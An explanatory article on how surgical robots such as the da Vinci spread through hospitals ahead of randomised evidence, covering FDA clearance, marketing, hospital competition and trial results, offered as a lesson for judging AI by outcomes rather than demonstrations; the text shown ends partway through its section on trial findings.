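# What the spread of surgical robots teaches about judging AI by outcomes rather than demonstrations

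## What is a surgical robot, and what would show that it helps patients?

A surgical robot is a machine that holds and moves instruments inside a patient's body while a surgeon steers it from a console. Surgeons use them to remove prostates, wombs and gallbladders, and to perform many other operations in the abdomen and chest. The best known is the da Vinci Surgical System, made by the Californian company Intuitive Surgical. It went on sale in the United States in 2000, and hospitals adopted it years before randomised trials showed whether patients did better with it.

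This history is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because striking demonstrations also attract buyers to AI systems, as do scores on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks developers use to test them. Evidence about how the systems affect people takes longer to gather. For surgical robots, much of that evidence is now available, so anyone can compare it with the early promise.

### The machine and its price

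A surgeon controls every movement of the da Vinci, so the word "robot" suggests more independence than it has. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, tells patients in its guide *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* that such a machine is "not actually a robot" because it cannot operate on anyone without a person directly in control. Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci, also states that a surgeon performs the entire procedure.

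The economist Ashtari Tafti describes the system's three parts in *Technology, Skills, and Performance*. The surgeon sits at a console near the operating table, looks at a picture from inside the body, and works finger loops, joysticks and foot pedals. A cart beside the patient carries mechanical arms that hold a camera and the surgical instruments. A separate vision cart links the console to the arms, and the instrument inside the patient turns when the surgeon's hand turns.

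The technical case for surgical robots starts with the awkwardness of ordinary keyhole surgery, in which the surgeon stands over the patient and works long instruments through small holes. Bren (2000), writing in the FDA's magazine when the da Vinci was new, described a 3D video display that magnifies the view up to 20 times and a built-in "wrist" at the end of the tools that allows finer and more intricate motions. The system also filters out hand tremor. For comfort, the console has an adjustable seat and arm support, and according to Ashtari Tafti the joysticks take less force to move than standard tools. Intuitive Surgical promised "superior visualization, enhanced dexterity, greater precision and ergonomic comfort" in its publicity. All four describe the surgeon's working conditions. They are good reasons to expect better operations, and a hospital may value a less tired surgeon for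 its own sake, but they do not show that patients do better.

Hospitals pay for these advantages in several ways. According to Ashtari Tafti, a robot costs $0.5 million to $2.5 million, depending on model, configuration and location, plus a service fee of up to $190,000 a year. It usually needs its own operating room, and surgeons and nurses need special training. *Technology Adoption and Market Allocation* (Horn, Sacarny and Zhou, 2021) cites an estimate that a robotic procedure costs a hospital on average 13 per cent more than the same procedure by conventional keyhole surgery.

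Part of that cost comes from the instruments, each of which is designed for a limited number of uses, so a hospital's costs rise with every robotic operation. In the second quarter of 2026 Intuitive, as the company now calls itself, reported earning $1.73 billion from instruments and accessories and $685 million from systems. Both figures include a smaller product line, Ion.

### Three ways to operate, and why the comparator matters

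In open surgery, the surgeon makes one large incision and works directly in the wound with hands and instruments. In laparoscopic surgery, or keyhole surgery, the surgeon passes a camera and long hand-held instruments through small incisions. Robot-assisted surgery is also keyhole surgery, but the surgeon sits at a console and controls robotic arms that move the instruments.

The conclusions researchers can draw about a surgical robot depend on the comparator, which is the method they compare it with. Suppose that patients go home a day earlier after a robot-assisted operation than after an open one. The robot-assisted operation also uses smaller cuts, and those alone might explain the whole difference. Comparing the robot with laparoscopy rules out that explanation, because laparoscopy also uses small cuts but no robot.

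Whether a robot should be compared with laparoscopy or with open surgery depends on how surgeons would otherwise do the operation. The prostate is hard to reach with a laparoscope, as Horn and colleagues note, and before robots most surgeons removed it by open surgery, so that was the realistic alternative for a man facing the operation in 2003. A defender of the robot can also argue that it deserves some credit for the smaller incision, because it made keyhole surgery practical for surgeons who would never have managed it by hand. Surgeons were already removing gallbladders laparoscopically, so for that operation the robot should be compared with laparoscopy.

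Operating time shows how much an assessment of surgical robots can depend on what they are compared with. A team at the University of Texas reviewed 50 randomised trials of abdominal and pelvic surgery, with more than 4,800 patients. According to the news release in Scimex's *Are robots in surgery better than regular ol' hands?*, robot-assisted operations took longer than laparoscopic ones, but the reviewers saw no obvious difference between robot-assisted and open surgery.

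### What to measure when a surgeon removes a prostate

Prostatectomy, the removal of the prostate, is the main surgical treatment for prostate cancer. The operation is delicate because the gland lies close to many blood vessels and important nerves, and it can leave men incontinent or with lasting sexual difficulties. One could report at least three kinds of things about such an operation.

A surgeon might show a video of robotic arms placing a row of neat stitches deep in the pelvis. This is a demonstration, a display of what a system can do under conditions that the presenter chose. The video is evidence that the instruments can reach that spot and sew there, but it does not show the operations that went less well or how the patient was doing a year later.

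The surgical team might instead report how much blood the patient lost. Blood loss is a surrogate measure, which researchers record because they expect it to predict something that matters. This is reasonable, since heavy bleeding is dangerous and a patient who bleeds less may recover faster. But when blood loss is already low, the patient may never notice a further reduction.

An outcome is a result that matters in itself to the people affected. After a prostatectomy, the outcomes that matter most are whether the man can hold his urine, whether he can have sex, and whether the cancer stays away. Less pain and fewer infections, which Ashtari Tafti lists among the promised benefits of robotic surgery, are also outcomes. A shorter hospital stay is partly an outcome, because patients value it, and partly a rough sign of recovery that researchers use.

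Some measures also take much longer to collect than others. The team knows the blood loss before the patient wakes up, but continence and sexual function can take months to return, and cancer control takes years to judge. Early reports on a new way of removing the prostate will therefore mostly cover surrogate measures, even when the reporting is honest.

### How the da Vinci reached the US market

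American law requires more evidence for high-risk medical devices than for others. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, a high-risk device needs premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently of any other product. A device of low or moderate risk can take an easier route, the 510(k), if something similar is already on the market. The manufacturer must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, called the predicate, and include clinical data only "as appropriate".

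The 510(k) route does not require a manufacturer to show that patients do better with the new device than with the old one, and some manufacturers complete it without studying patients. The FDA argues that stricter requirements for lower-risk devices would delay useful products and take staff away from reviewing more dangerous devices. It adds that fewer than 2 per cent of 510(k) devices a year are subject to a recall in its two most serious classes.

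The FDA cleared the da Vinci through the 510(k) route in a letter dated 11 July 2000, which Innolitics reproduces with Intuitive's summary in *Intuitive Surgical Endoscopic Instruments, Intuitive Surgical Endoscopic Instrument Control System*. The predicates were standard keyhole instruments and an earlier version of Intuitive's own control system. The letter listed gallbladder removal and a procedure for severe heartburn as examples of suitable operations, but did not mention the prostate. It also required a new submission for any change that took the surgeon away from the patient's immediate vicinity.

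Intuitive had clinical evidence. The company's summary refers to an extensive randomised study, and Bren reports results from 113 operations with the robot and 132 by standard laparoscopy. Safety and effectiveness were comparable, but the robotic operations took 40 to 50 minutes longer, which Bren attributed partly to inexperience with the machine. Standard laparoscopy was a sensible comparator for gallbladder surgery, and this was more evidence than some later models had. Innolitics' *Intuitive Surgical da Vinci Surgical System, Model IS2000* reports that the manufacturer supplied only bench tests for one successor. Innolitics' *Da Vinci Surgical System, EndoWrist Instruments and Accessories* lists bench tests, 10 cadavers and 30 live animals for another, with no human clinical data. A regulator can reasonably accept less evidence for a modified version of a known machine, but a hospital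 that bought the newer model could not treat its clearance as new evidence about patients.

Intuitive Surgical's annual report for 2001 dates the clearance for laparoscopic prostatectomy to May of that year, ten months after the first clearance. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record for that month shows an application received on 3 April and a decision on 30 May. Eight weeks is far too short to learn whether men stay continent or free of cancer, and the 510(k) process did not require the company to find out.

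In its guide for patients, the FDA describes robot-assisted surgery as safe and effective for certain procedures when surgeons are properly trained and use the robot properly. It also explains that it cleared robots for operations common in cancer patients, such as prostatectomy, based on 30 days of follow-up, which is long enough to detect a bad infection or an early death. The agency has not authorised any surgical robot specifically to prevent or treat cancer. Surgeons may still use the robots on cancer patients because the FDA generally does not regulate how doctors practise medicine.

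### Randomised trials and observational studies

To learn whether men do better after a robotic prostatectomy than after an open one, researchers have to compare two groups, and the reliability of the comparison depends heavily on how each man came to be in his group. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the method by chance, so the groups differ only by luck and by the method, and luck matters less as the trial gets larger. In an observational study, researchers compare people who received different methods for reasons the researchers did not control. In Ashtari Tafti's hospital records from England, the men who had robotic surgery were younger and healthier than the men who had traditional surgery, with fewer earlier hospital admissions, so they would probably have recovered better whatever the surgeon used. This is selection bias, a false difference that arises because the people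 who got one method differed from the start. Researchers can adjust for it statistically, but only using the facts that someone recorded. Observational studies can, however, follow many thousands of patients of ordinary surgeons for years, which few surgical trials can do.

The FDA changed the da Vinci's label in 2024 because of one such study. Intuitive used insurance claims to compare 18,949 men who had a robotic prostatectomy between 2007 and 2014 with 5,401 who had open surgery. The company aimed to show that survival after robotic surgery was "non-inferior", meaning no more than two percentage points worse (FDA, 2024). The groups differed in that 10.7 per cent of the open-surgery patients had another cancer, against 8.3 per cent of the robotic patients, and the open operations tended to be from earlier years.

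Innolitics' *da Vinci Xi Surgical System (IS4000); da Vinci X Surgical System (IS4200)* gives five-year survival of 96.13 per cent after robotic surgery and 95.65 per cent after open surgery, a raw gap of 0.48 points in the robot's favour. Adjusting for recorded differences between the patients reduced the gap to 0.20 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from -0.46 to 0.86. The adjusted gap was 1.09 points at seven years, with an interval that excluded zero, and 0.88 points at ten years, with an interval that included zero. The recorded differences accounted for more than half of the robot's apparent advantage at both five and ten years, and there may have been unrecorded differences too. The level of PSA, a blood protein that helps doctors judge how serious a prostate cancer is, was missing for 76 per cent of the patients who had robotic surgery and 81 per cent of the rest.

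Even so, the study gives a man choosing the robot reasonable reassurance that he is not giving up years of life for a smaller scar. The FDA amended the label to state that prostatectomy is the only listed procedure for which overall survival has been evaluated. That evaluation does not cover recurrence of the cancer, and the study had no endpoint for continence or sexual function.

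## How did surgical robots spread, and what drove it?

Surgeons in the United States switched to the robot for most prostate removals within about ten years, before anyone had reported a well-designed randomised comparison with open surgery. Hospitals then used the same machines for hernia, bowel and gallbladder operations. Advertising, patients' trust in new technology and rivalry between hospitals all seem to have helped. But surgeons also had a practical reason to switch, because the robot let them do a keyhole prostate operation that few had managed to learn by hand. This explains much of the switch in prostate surgery, but much less of the spread to hernia repair.

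### Prostate surgery changed before the trials reported

Among American surgeons who removed prostates, the share who used the robot for more than half of their prostatectomies that year rose from 0.7 per cent in 2003 to 42 per cent in 2010 (Chang, Kibel and colleagues, 2015, *The impact of robotic surgery on the surgical management of prostate cancer*). Surgeons who operated often were more likely to switch, so the robot's share of operations was higher than the share of surgeons who had switched. In 2010 and 2011, the robot was used in 67.6 per cent of 30,345 prostatectomies (Wright, Tergas and colleagues, *Effect of regional hospital competition and hospital financial status*).

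By 2013, surgeons were using robots in 85 per cent of prostatectomies, according to *The Impact of Minimally Invasive Prostatectomy on Practice Patterns of American Urologists* (Oberlin, Flum and colleagues, 2016). The paper used the six-month logs of operations that urologists submit for certification. Its figure for 2003, 22 per cent, is less reliable and could be too high, because the billing code covers laparoscopic prostatectomy both with and without a robot. This hardly affects the 2013 figure, since laparoscopy without a robot had fallen to less than 1 per cent of prostatectomies by 2008–2009.

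*Robotic surgery* (Tan, Ta and Kelly, 2022) dates the first well-designed randomised trial of robotic prostatectomy to 2016, when an Australian team compared it with open surgery. Surgeons already had some evidence by 2011, when *Tracking the Rise of Robotic Surgery for Prostate Cancer*, in the US National Cancer Institute's *NCI Cancer Bulletin*, described general agreement that patients lost less blood and left hospital sooner after robotic surgery than after open surgery. The urologist William Lowrance told the magazine that there was still no clear answer on cancer control, continence and sexual function.

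Trials became harder to run once patients wanted the robot. Ash Tewari, a surgeon in New York who did nearly 600 robotic prostatectomies a year, had approval for a randomised comparison with open surgery, but he told NCI Cancer Bulletin that too few patients would accept the chance of being assigned to open surgery. Tan and colleagues describe the same problem in a British trial of bladder removal, where most patients who declined to take part already preferred one of the operations, usually the new one. They also blame surgeons, who learn the new method, become its advocates and lose interest in testing it.

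Their own hospital in London overcame this by no longer offering the fully robotic operation outside a trial, even though its surgeons were already using the robot for more than 95 per cent of bladder removals. Nine British sites then recruited the 320 patients they needed within 36 months. So a hospital can still test a method after adopting it, as long as its surgeons are willing to withhold it outside the trial, but few surgeons were willing to do this.

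### From prostates to hernias

*The Impact of Ads on Robot-Assisted Surgery Acceptance* (Yoon and Kim, 2023) cites estimates that surgeons in the United States performed 136,000 robotic operations of all kinds in 2008 and 664,000 in 2017. General surgery, which includes hernia repair and operations on the bowel and gallbladder, contributed the most to that growth.

The best record of the growth of robotic surgery within general surgery comes from Michigan. *Trends in the Adoption of Robotic Surgery for Common Surgical Procedures* (Sheetz, Claflin and Dimick, 2020) used registry data on 169,404 patients at 73 hospitals. Trained nurses identified the surgical method from the surgeon's report of each operation, which is more accurate than using bills. Between January 2012 and June 2018, the robot's share of general surgery rose from 1.8 to 15.1 per cent, and the share of surgeons who used it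 rose from 8.7 to 35.1 per cent.

| Operation | Robotic share in 2012 (%) | Robotic share in 2018 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inguinal (groin) hernia repair | 0.7 | 28.8 |
| Ventral (abdominal wall) hernia repair | 0.5 | 22.4 |
| Removal of the rectum | 3.1 | 26.7 |
| Surgery for acid reflux | 5.4 | 26.0 |
| Removal of part of the colon | 2.5 | 16.3 |
| Gallbladder removal | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Complex cancer operations | 2.1 | 3.9 |

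Robot use grew most in inguinal hernia repair, a common and fairly low-risk operation for which Sheetz and colleagues see little theoretical benefit from a robot. One might expect surgeons to use a machine built for delicate work mostly in the hardest operations. Rectal surgery, which takes place deep in the pelvis, fits that expectation, but in complex cancer operations robot use rose by less than two percentage points.

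Which method the robot replaced also matters, because only patients who would otherwise have had open surgery get smaller cuts from it. Across the whole registry, open surgery fell from 42.4 to 32.4 per cent of operations, which suggests that many patients were in this group.

Sheetz and colleagues also compared trends before and after the first robotic operation at the 23 hospitals that started robotic general surgery during the study. Before it, laparoscopy's share of operations had been rising by 1.3 percentage points a year and open surgery's had been falling by 1.6. Afterwards, laparoscopy's share fell by 0.3 points a year, and the decline in open surgery slowed to 0.4. The hospitals were already moving from large incisions to small ones, and without the robot, surgeons would probably have done many of the robotic operations laparoscopically.

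The data support only "probably", because the researchers did not estimate what would have happened without the robot. The pattern also varied between operations. In colon surgery, laparoscopy averaged 32.7 per cent of operations before the robot arrived and 37.7 per cent after, while open surgery fell from 64.1 to 52.5 per cent. In inguinal hernia repair, laparoscopy's share had been falling by a percentage point a year before the robot arrived, and then began to rise. Some patients in these hospitals may well have had keyhole surgery instead of a large wound because of the robot.

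Robotic surgery has continued to spread since. *Rising use of robotic-assisted surgery in hysterectomy, cholecystectomy, and inguinal hernia repair* (2026), from the health-data company Truveta, describes a more than six-fold increase between 2018 and 2025 in the use of robots for gallbladder removal (cholecystectomy), which surgeons had long done laparoscopically. Truveta's robotic patients tended to have more existing illnesses than the others, unlike the English men who had robotic prostatectomies, who tended to have fewer. A comparison that ignores this difference could make the robot look worse than it is.

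### Why surgeons wanted it

Surgeons can take up a new method quickly without a robot. *Diffusion and adoption of the surgical robot in urology* dates the first laparoscopic gallbladder removal in the United States to 1988, and by 1992 surgeons were doing an estimated 80 per cent of these operations that way. The same review reports that most urologists did not take up laparoscopic prostatectomy, even after it became faster. The team that first did one, in 1992, took an average of 9.4 hours over its first nine operations, and by 1999 another team had reduced the average to 4.5 hours over 65 patients.

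The same review explains this by the learning curve, the improvement in a surgeon's results as cases accumulate. It estimates that a surgeon needs 200 to 750 cases to become competent at laparoscopic prostatectomy, against about 40 for the robotic operation. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because 40 is the number of cases needed to bring the operating time below four hours, and speed doesn't guarantee skill, but the difference is still large enough to matter. In the logs that Oberlin and colleagues studied, the median surgeon who used the robot did eight prostatectomies with it in six months. At sixteen a year, 40 cases take two and a half years and 200 take more than twelve. For a urologist with an ordinary practice, the robot was the only realistic way to learn keyhole prostate surgery.

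The robot is also easier on the surgeon's body. *Diffusion and adoption of the surgical robot in urology* cites a survey in which half of surgeons reported neck or back pain after open prostatectomy and 56 per cent after laparoscopic prostatectomy, compared with 23 per cent after operating with the robot.

British surgeons gave similar reasons when asked to rank their motives for taking up the robot in *Opinion, uptake and current practice of robot-assisted upper gastrointestinal and oesophagogastric surgery* (May-Miller, Markar and colleagues, 2024). Ergonomics came first and patients' short-term outcomes second, among both surgeons who already used a robot and those who did not. Keeping pace with modern technology ranked fourth among users and third among non-users, while the unit's prestige ranked sixth and eighth. Cost-effectiveness came last in both groups.

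Many of the surgeons had reason to worry about comfort. Of the 70 who answered the questions about pain, 55 had suffered muscle or joint pain in the past year, and 15 had at some point been unable to carry out normal activities because of it. But the survey is a weak test of prestige as a motive. It reached 81 people through mailing lists, social media and a conference on robotic surgery, and more than half of them already operated with robots. People may also be reluctant to admit that they want a robot because a nearby hospital has one. Surgeons who did not yet use the robot ranked "keep pace with other units" fifth, three places higher than its users did.

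Some surgeons also found that the robot let them offer keyhole surgery to patients who would otherwise have had open surgery. Warner Huh, a gynaecological cancer surgeon in Alabama, told NCI Cancer Bulletin that laparoscopy was often impossible in very obese women, who therefore had open surgery and sometimes suffered terrible wound complications. With the robot, he said, their usual stay fell from four or five days to 24 hours or less, and their complication rate fell from between 5 and 10 per cent to 1 or 2 per cent. This is one surgeon's account, without a randomised control group, but a benefit is most plausible where the robot replaces open surgery with keyhole surgery. Other surgeons found the robot less useful. Marty Makary of Johns Hopkins University did most operations by conventional laparoscopy, even complex ones on the pancreas, because the robot gave too little sense of touch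 and took longer.

### What hospitals told patients

Makary also led a study of how hospitals advertised the robot. *Robotic Surgery Claims on United States Hospital Websites* examined a random sample of 400 sites in June 2010 and found that 41 per cent described robotic surgery. Of these, 73 per cent used images or text from the manufacturer and 33 per cent linked to its website. Claims of clinical superiority appeared on 86 per cent, apparently of the sites that described robotic surgery, which would be about 140 hospitals. Almost a third claimed better cancer control. Only 2 per cent said what they were comparing the robot with, and none mentioned any risk.

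*The commercialization of robotic surgery* (Schiavone, Kuo and colleagues, 2012) checked 432 hospitals with more than 200 beds and found that 192 marketed robotic gynaecological surgery online. Nearly half of these hospitals' sites named a comparison group, but only 3.7 per cent mentioned the cost, the same share mentioned the longer operating time, and 1.6 per cent mentioned complications.

Even a true claim about robotic surgery can mislead without a stated comparison. Robotic prostatectomy involved less blood loss and a shorter hospital stay than open surgery, but robotic gallbladder removal did not have these advantages over laparoscopy. The research did not support the claim that robotic surgery controlled cancer better than open surgery or laparoscopy.

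American rules allowed hospitals to do this. Drug manufacturers must present risks as well as benefits when they advertise to the public, but Yoon and Kim note that this requirement does not apply to advertisements for robotic surgery. The Federal Trade Commission, a general consumer regulator, oversees hospitals' own marketing. *Diffusion and adoption of the surgical robot in urology* reports that the FTC has historically enforced looser standards than the FDA.

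Yoon and Kim tested whether the advertisements worked, using about 140,000 patient records from Florida and data on television advertising there from 2011 to 2015. They compared patients near the borders between television markets, where people who live close together can see different advertisements. For every extra dollar that hospitals spent on advertising per 100 residents in a quarter, patients were 13.9 per cent more likely to have robotic surgery. The effect was stronger among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

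Yoon and Kim do not treat this as simple deception. Patients who had robotic surgery left hospital about five hours sooner, and a patient who pays little out of pocket may be better off for seeing the advertisement, although they found no long-term health benefit. Their study explains little about how the robot first caught on. Surgeons were already using it for most prostatectomies by 2011. Television advertising may have sped up the robot's later growth in Florida, but its earlier spread had other causes.

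### Did patients go where the robots were?

Lowrance told NCI Cancer Bulletin that men often arrived already wanting the robot because of something on the internet or a friend's good experience. To find out how much such preferences affected hospitals, Horn and colleagues used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change at hospitals that bought a robot with the change over the same years at hospitals that did not.

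Suppose that hospitals without a robot go from ten prostatectomies a year to seven because doctors are recommending surgery less often, while a hospital that buys a robot goes from ten to fourteen. Had it followed the others, it would have done seven, so the robot's estimated effect is to double the number of operations, even though the raw increase is only 40 per cent. The adjustment matters because prostatectomies among patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, fell by 32 per cent over the study period as doctors increasingly monitored slow-growing cancers instead of operating.

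Horn and colleagues applied this to Medicare records from 1998 to 2015 at 2,261 hospitals, about half of which bought a robot. Price should have had little influence on where these patients went, since Medicare and the extra insurance that many of them hold cover most of it at any hospital. After a purchase, hospital stays for prostate cancer rose by about 80 per cent and prostatectomies by about 99 per cent. The records show only 7.8 more stays and 7.6 more prostatectomies a year at the average hospital, because they cover only some of its patients. Prostate cancer stays were about 19 per cent higher in the year of purchase and more than double from the third year on.

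A hospital can gain these patients by operating on men who would otherwise have had another treatment or none, or by attracting men who would have had the same operation at another hospital. To separate the two, Horn and colleagues repeated the analysis for 306 regions where patients tend to stay for specialist care. A man who changes hospitals within his region doesn't change the regional total, so an increase in that total suggests more surgery overall.

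Regional totals did increase. If every hospital in a region went from having no robot to having one, the estimates imply about 32 per cent more prostate cancer stays and 40 per cent more prostatectomies (28 and 34 log points). In log points, this is just under half of the effect on a single hospital, so very roughly half of a hospital's gain was new surgery and the rest was surgery its rivals would otherwise have done. Few regions went from no hospitals having a robot to all of them having one, so the actual increases were smaller.

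More surgery does not necessarily help patients, because prostatectomy can do harm and some prostate cancers never need it. Horn and colleagues found that the extra patients at a hospital were on average 3.9 years younger than its existing ones and somewhat healthier. At the regional level, they detected no increase in surgery among men of 75 or over, or among men with five or more chronic conditions. This matters because frail old men would have had little time to benefit. But insurance records do not include the stage of the cancer, so some of the younger men may have had tumours that their doctors could safely have monitored instead.

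The calculation assumes that hospitals with and without robots would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Their numbers changed at nearly the same rate before the purchases, which supports the assumption, but something else could have happened at the moment of purchase. A hospital that spends two million dollars on a robot might recruit a well-known surgeon to use it, and the method would attribute that surgeon's patients to the robot. The records also don't show whether the patient or the referring doctor chose the hospital.

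Still, similar patterns have turned up elsewhere. NCI Cancer Bulletin describes a study of New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania in which prostatectomies rose at hospitals that acquired robots and fell at those that did not. Tan and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that men in England, where patients do not pay for the operation, bypassed hospitals without a robot to reach one that had it. *Robotic Surgical System Adoption and Radical Prostatectomy Volume in Japan*, by Funada, Kamei and colleagues, studied hospitals between 2016 and 2023 and also found more prostatectomies after a purchase, but could not tell whether the increase came from new surgery or from patients drawn from other hospitals.

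American patients with private insurance may have had another reason to choose the robot. *Assessment of Out-of-Pocket Costs for Robotic Cancer Surgery in US Adults* reports significantly lower out-of-pocket costs for patients who had robotic surgery, even though it cost the hospital more.

### Rivalry between hospitals

If patients go to the hospital with the robot, its neighbours have a reason to buy one too. In *Are hospitals “keeping up with the Joneses”?*, Li, Gail and colleagues followed 554 hospitals in seven states from 2001 to 2008, when 134 had a robot. A hospital's odds of buying one were 1.71 times as high if its nearest neighbour already had one, after adjustment for size, teaching status, location and number of operations. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.07 to 2.72, so the effect could be slight or large. In *Factors associated with adoption of robotic surgical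 technology in US hospitals*, Barbash, Friedman and colleagues (2014) also found that hospitals were more likely to buy a robot if a larger share of the other hospitals in their area had bought one.

Imitation is one explanation. Another is that neighbouring hospitals draw on the same patients and hire from the same pool of surgeons. If a city has many men with prostate cancer and good insurance, several of its hospitals may buy robots at about the same time without imitating one another.

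Wright and colleagues looked at patients instead of purchases, studying 221,637 people who had one of five operations at 1,370 hospitals. They measured competition by how evenly the hospitals in an area divided its business. A man having a prostatectomy was 2.64 times as likely to have it done with the robot in highly competitive areas as in uncompetitive ones. For a hysterectomy, the removal of the womb, the ratio was 5.30. When they restricted the analysis to hospitals that already did robotic surgery, they no longer found a link between competition and use of the robot.

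The link between competition and robot use disappeared among hospitals that owned a robot, which suggests that competition mainly affects the decision to buy one. If competition also made individual surgeons choose the robot more often, the link should have persisted among those hospitals.

*Hospital robotic use for colorectal cancer care* studied 159 Florida hospitals between 2013 and 2015 and found no link between competition and robotic surgery for colorectal cancer, although robots were more common where incomes were higher. This may not contradict the view that competition led hospitals to buy robots. By then many hospitals would already have bought one for prostate surgery or hysterectomies, and would only have had to decide how to use it. The Florida result is a reason to doubt that competition affects every robotic operation, but it is weaker evidence about why hospitals bought the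 machines ten years earlier.

Direct profit from each operation seems to have mattered less. Medicare pays a hospital the same for a robotic operation as for a laparoscopic one. Private insurers pay more than twice what Medicare does on average, but robotic surgery did not spread further among their patients. *Trends in Use of Robotic Surgery for Privately Insured Patients* (Bonner, Thumma and colleagues, 2023) found that between 2010 and 2018 the robot's share of hernia, colon and rectal surgery rose from 0.5 to 11.9 per cent among Medicare patients and from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent among the privately insured.

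This does not rule out money as a cause. A hospital that has bought a robot to attract patients may use it on all of them, whoever pays. It also has to pay for the machine and its service contract however many operations it does, so doing more operations lowers the average cost of each. Administrators hoped that savings from shorter stays would cover the rest. *Diffusion and adoption of the surgical robot in urology* traces that hope to a 2002 pilot study, in which 63 per cent of patients who had robotic surgery went home within 24 hours and none of the open-surgery patients did. Most later studies found that the robot cost more even in busy hospitals, because of the instruments and service contracts. However, Lowrance's team calculated that a year of care cost about the same after either operation, excluding the price of the robot.

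### Teaching hospitals bought early and compared little

Teaching hospitals do much of medicine's research, so they were well placed to find out whether the robot worked. They were also more likely than other hospitals to buy it early. Makarov, Li and colleagues (2016) found that 45.5 per cent of major teaching hospitals acquired a robot in the early phase of adoption, compared with 18.0 per cent of minor teaching hospitals and 8.0 per cent of the rest.

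By 2008, researchers had published only 24 studies comparing the results of robotic prostatectomy and the older methods. Ten had enough patients to detect a difference, and six involved more than one institution. American surgeons did about 58,000 robotic prostatectomies in 2008, according to figures the urologist Hugh Lavery presented in 2011. If hospitals had randomly assigned even one in fifty of those patients to robotic surgery or an older method, the trial would have included more than a thousand men.

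Surgeons had one good reason to delay a trial. In the first years, it would have compared beginners with the robot to experts at open surgery, so a poor result might have reflected the surgeons' inexperience rather than the robot. But patients were being harmed by that inexperience anyway. Carr's *Rapid Surgical Innovation Puts Patients at Risk for Medical Errors* describes research from the University of California, San Diego, which found that the risk of harm to patients doubled in 2006, when teaching hospitals' adoption of robotic prostatectomy peaked. By the time surgeons had enough practice for a fair test, as in Tewari's case, patients were refusing to take part.

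Buying first probably brought one benefit. Chang and colleagues found that the number of surgeons doing prostatectomies fell from about 10,000 to 8,200 between 2003 and 2010, while the share of operations by surgeons who did more than 24 a year rose from 10 to 45 per cent. Surgeons who frequently do an operation tend to get better results. A man who went to a robotic hospital in 2010 may therefore have done better than he would have in 2003 because his surgeon was more practised. That would make the robot look good in any comparison that didn't adjust for the surgeon's experience.

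### The same machine, but different reasons

Each cause's contribution is hard to estimate because the causes tend to occur together. A large teaching hospital in a big city is likely to have busy surgeons, nearby rivals, a marketing department and many prostate patients. Researchers can adjust for some of these factors, but no study measured all of them, and hospitals did not buy robots at random.

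If the robot spread because it made difficult keyhole surgery possible, it should have spread fastest where laparoscopy had failed, and in England it did. *Trends in the diffusion of robotic surgery* describes rapid growth in prostatectomy, moderate growth in operations that remove part of a kidney, and slow growth in hysterectomy. The publicly funded National Health Service has less money for such machines than American hospitals do, and its surgeons seem to have used them first where the technical case was strongest. But this pattern is only weak evidence for the explanation, because the health service's decision to fund robotic prostatectomy as a specialist treatment also encouraged its growth.

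In Michigan, the robot spread much further into operations for which surgeons already had a keyhole method. Difficulty cannot explain why more than a quarter of inguinal hernia repairs there were robotic by 2018. Ownership can explain more of it. By then, 55 of the 73 hospitals had started robotic general surgery, and surgeons need much less reason to use a machine their hospital has already bought. Surgeons may also have found the robot more comfortable, or used it to give keyhole repairs to patients who would otherwise have had open ones. The registry did not record why surgeons chose each method.

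## What did randomised trials find once they were run?

Randomised trials have compared robotic surgery with open surgery or laparoscopy for many of the operations described so far. Patients seldom did worse with the robot. They often bled less and recovered a little sooner than after open surgery, and in the largest rectal cancer trial, the cancer returned near its original site less often than after laparoscopy. Many other comparisons showed no clear difference, either because the results were very similar or because the trial was too small to detect one.

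Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. A difference that misses this standard may still be real. The confidence interval is more informative, because it gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. A narrow range around zero is evidence that two operations are about equally good, while a wide range that includes a large benefit means one may still be much better.

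### Prostate removal

Brazilian researchers presented early results from a randomised comparison of robotic and open surgery at an American urology meeting in 2011. They reported fewer ill effects with robotic surgery, according to Urology Times' *Robotic radical prostatectomy shows less morbidity than open technique* (2011). The Australian trial that followed in 2016 took place at the Royal Brisbane and Women's Hospital. Its researchers enrolled 326 men aged 35 to 70 who had already chosen surgery and whose cancer appeared confined to the prostate. A computer assigned half of them to each operation.

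Gardiner, Yaxley and colleagues published the plan for their trial in *A randomised trial of robotic and open prostatectomy* (2012) while they were still recruiting, which made it harder to change the main outcomes later without anyone noticing. The men knew which operation they had had, but the researchers who analysed the data and the pathologist who examined the tissue did not.

The main outcomes included urinary and sexual function, which the men rated on the EPIC questionnaire. Its scales run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning better function. *Robot-assisted laparoscopic prostatectomy versus open radical retropubic prostatectomy*, by Yaxley, Coughlin and colleagues, reported the first 12 weeks. In 2018, Coughlin, Yaxley and colleagues reported the results up to two years under the same main title.

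| Time after surgery | Urinary score, robot | Urinary score, open | Sexual score, robot | Sexual score, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 71.1 | 74.5 | 32.7 | 30.7 |
| 12 weeks | 82.5 | 83.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 |
| 6 months | 88.7 | 88.5 | 37.4 | 38.6 |
| 12 months | 90.8 | 91.5 | 42.3 | 42.5 |
| 24 months | 91.3 | 90.9 | 45.7 | 46.9 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The later scores also passed equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference larger than a margin fixed in advance. Passing such a test is stronger evidence of similar results than failing to find a difference. Sexual function was still poor two years after either operation, so for a man worried about it, whether to have surgery may matter more than which method is used.

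Robotic surgery looked safer in the short term. After the operation, 6 men (4 per cent) who had robotic surgery and 14 (9 per cent) who had open surgery had complications, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). During the operation, 3 men (2 per cent) in the robotic group and 12 (8 per cent) in the open group had an adverse event.

Results on cancer control were mixed. In 15 per cent of the robotic group and 10 per cent of the open group, the pathologist found cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue, a sign that the surgeon may have left some behind. Chance could easily explain the difference between the groups. But two years later, blood tests suggested that the cancer had returned in 4 men (3 per cent) after robotic surgery, compared with 13 (9 per cent) after open surgery.

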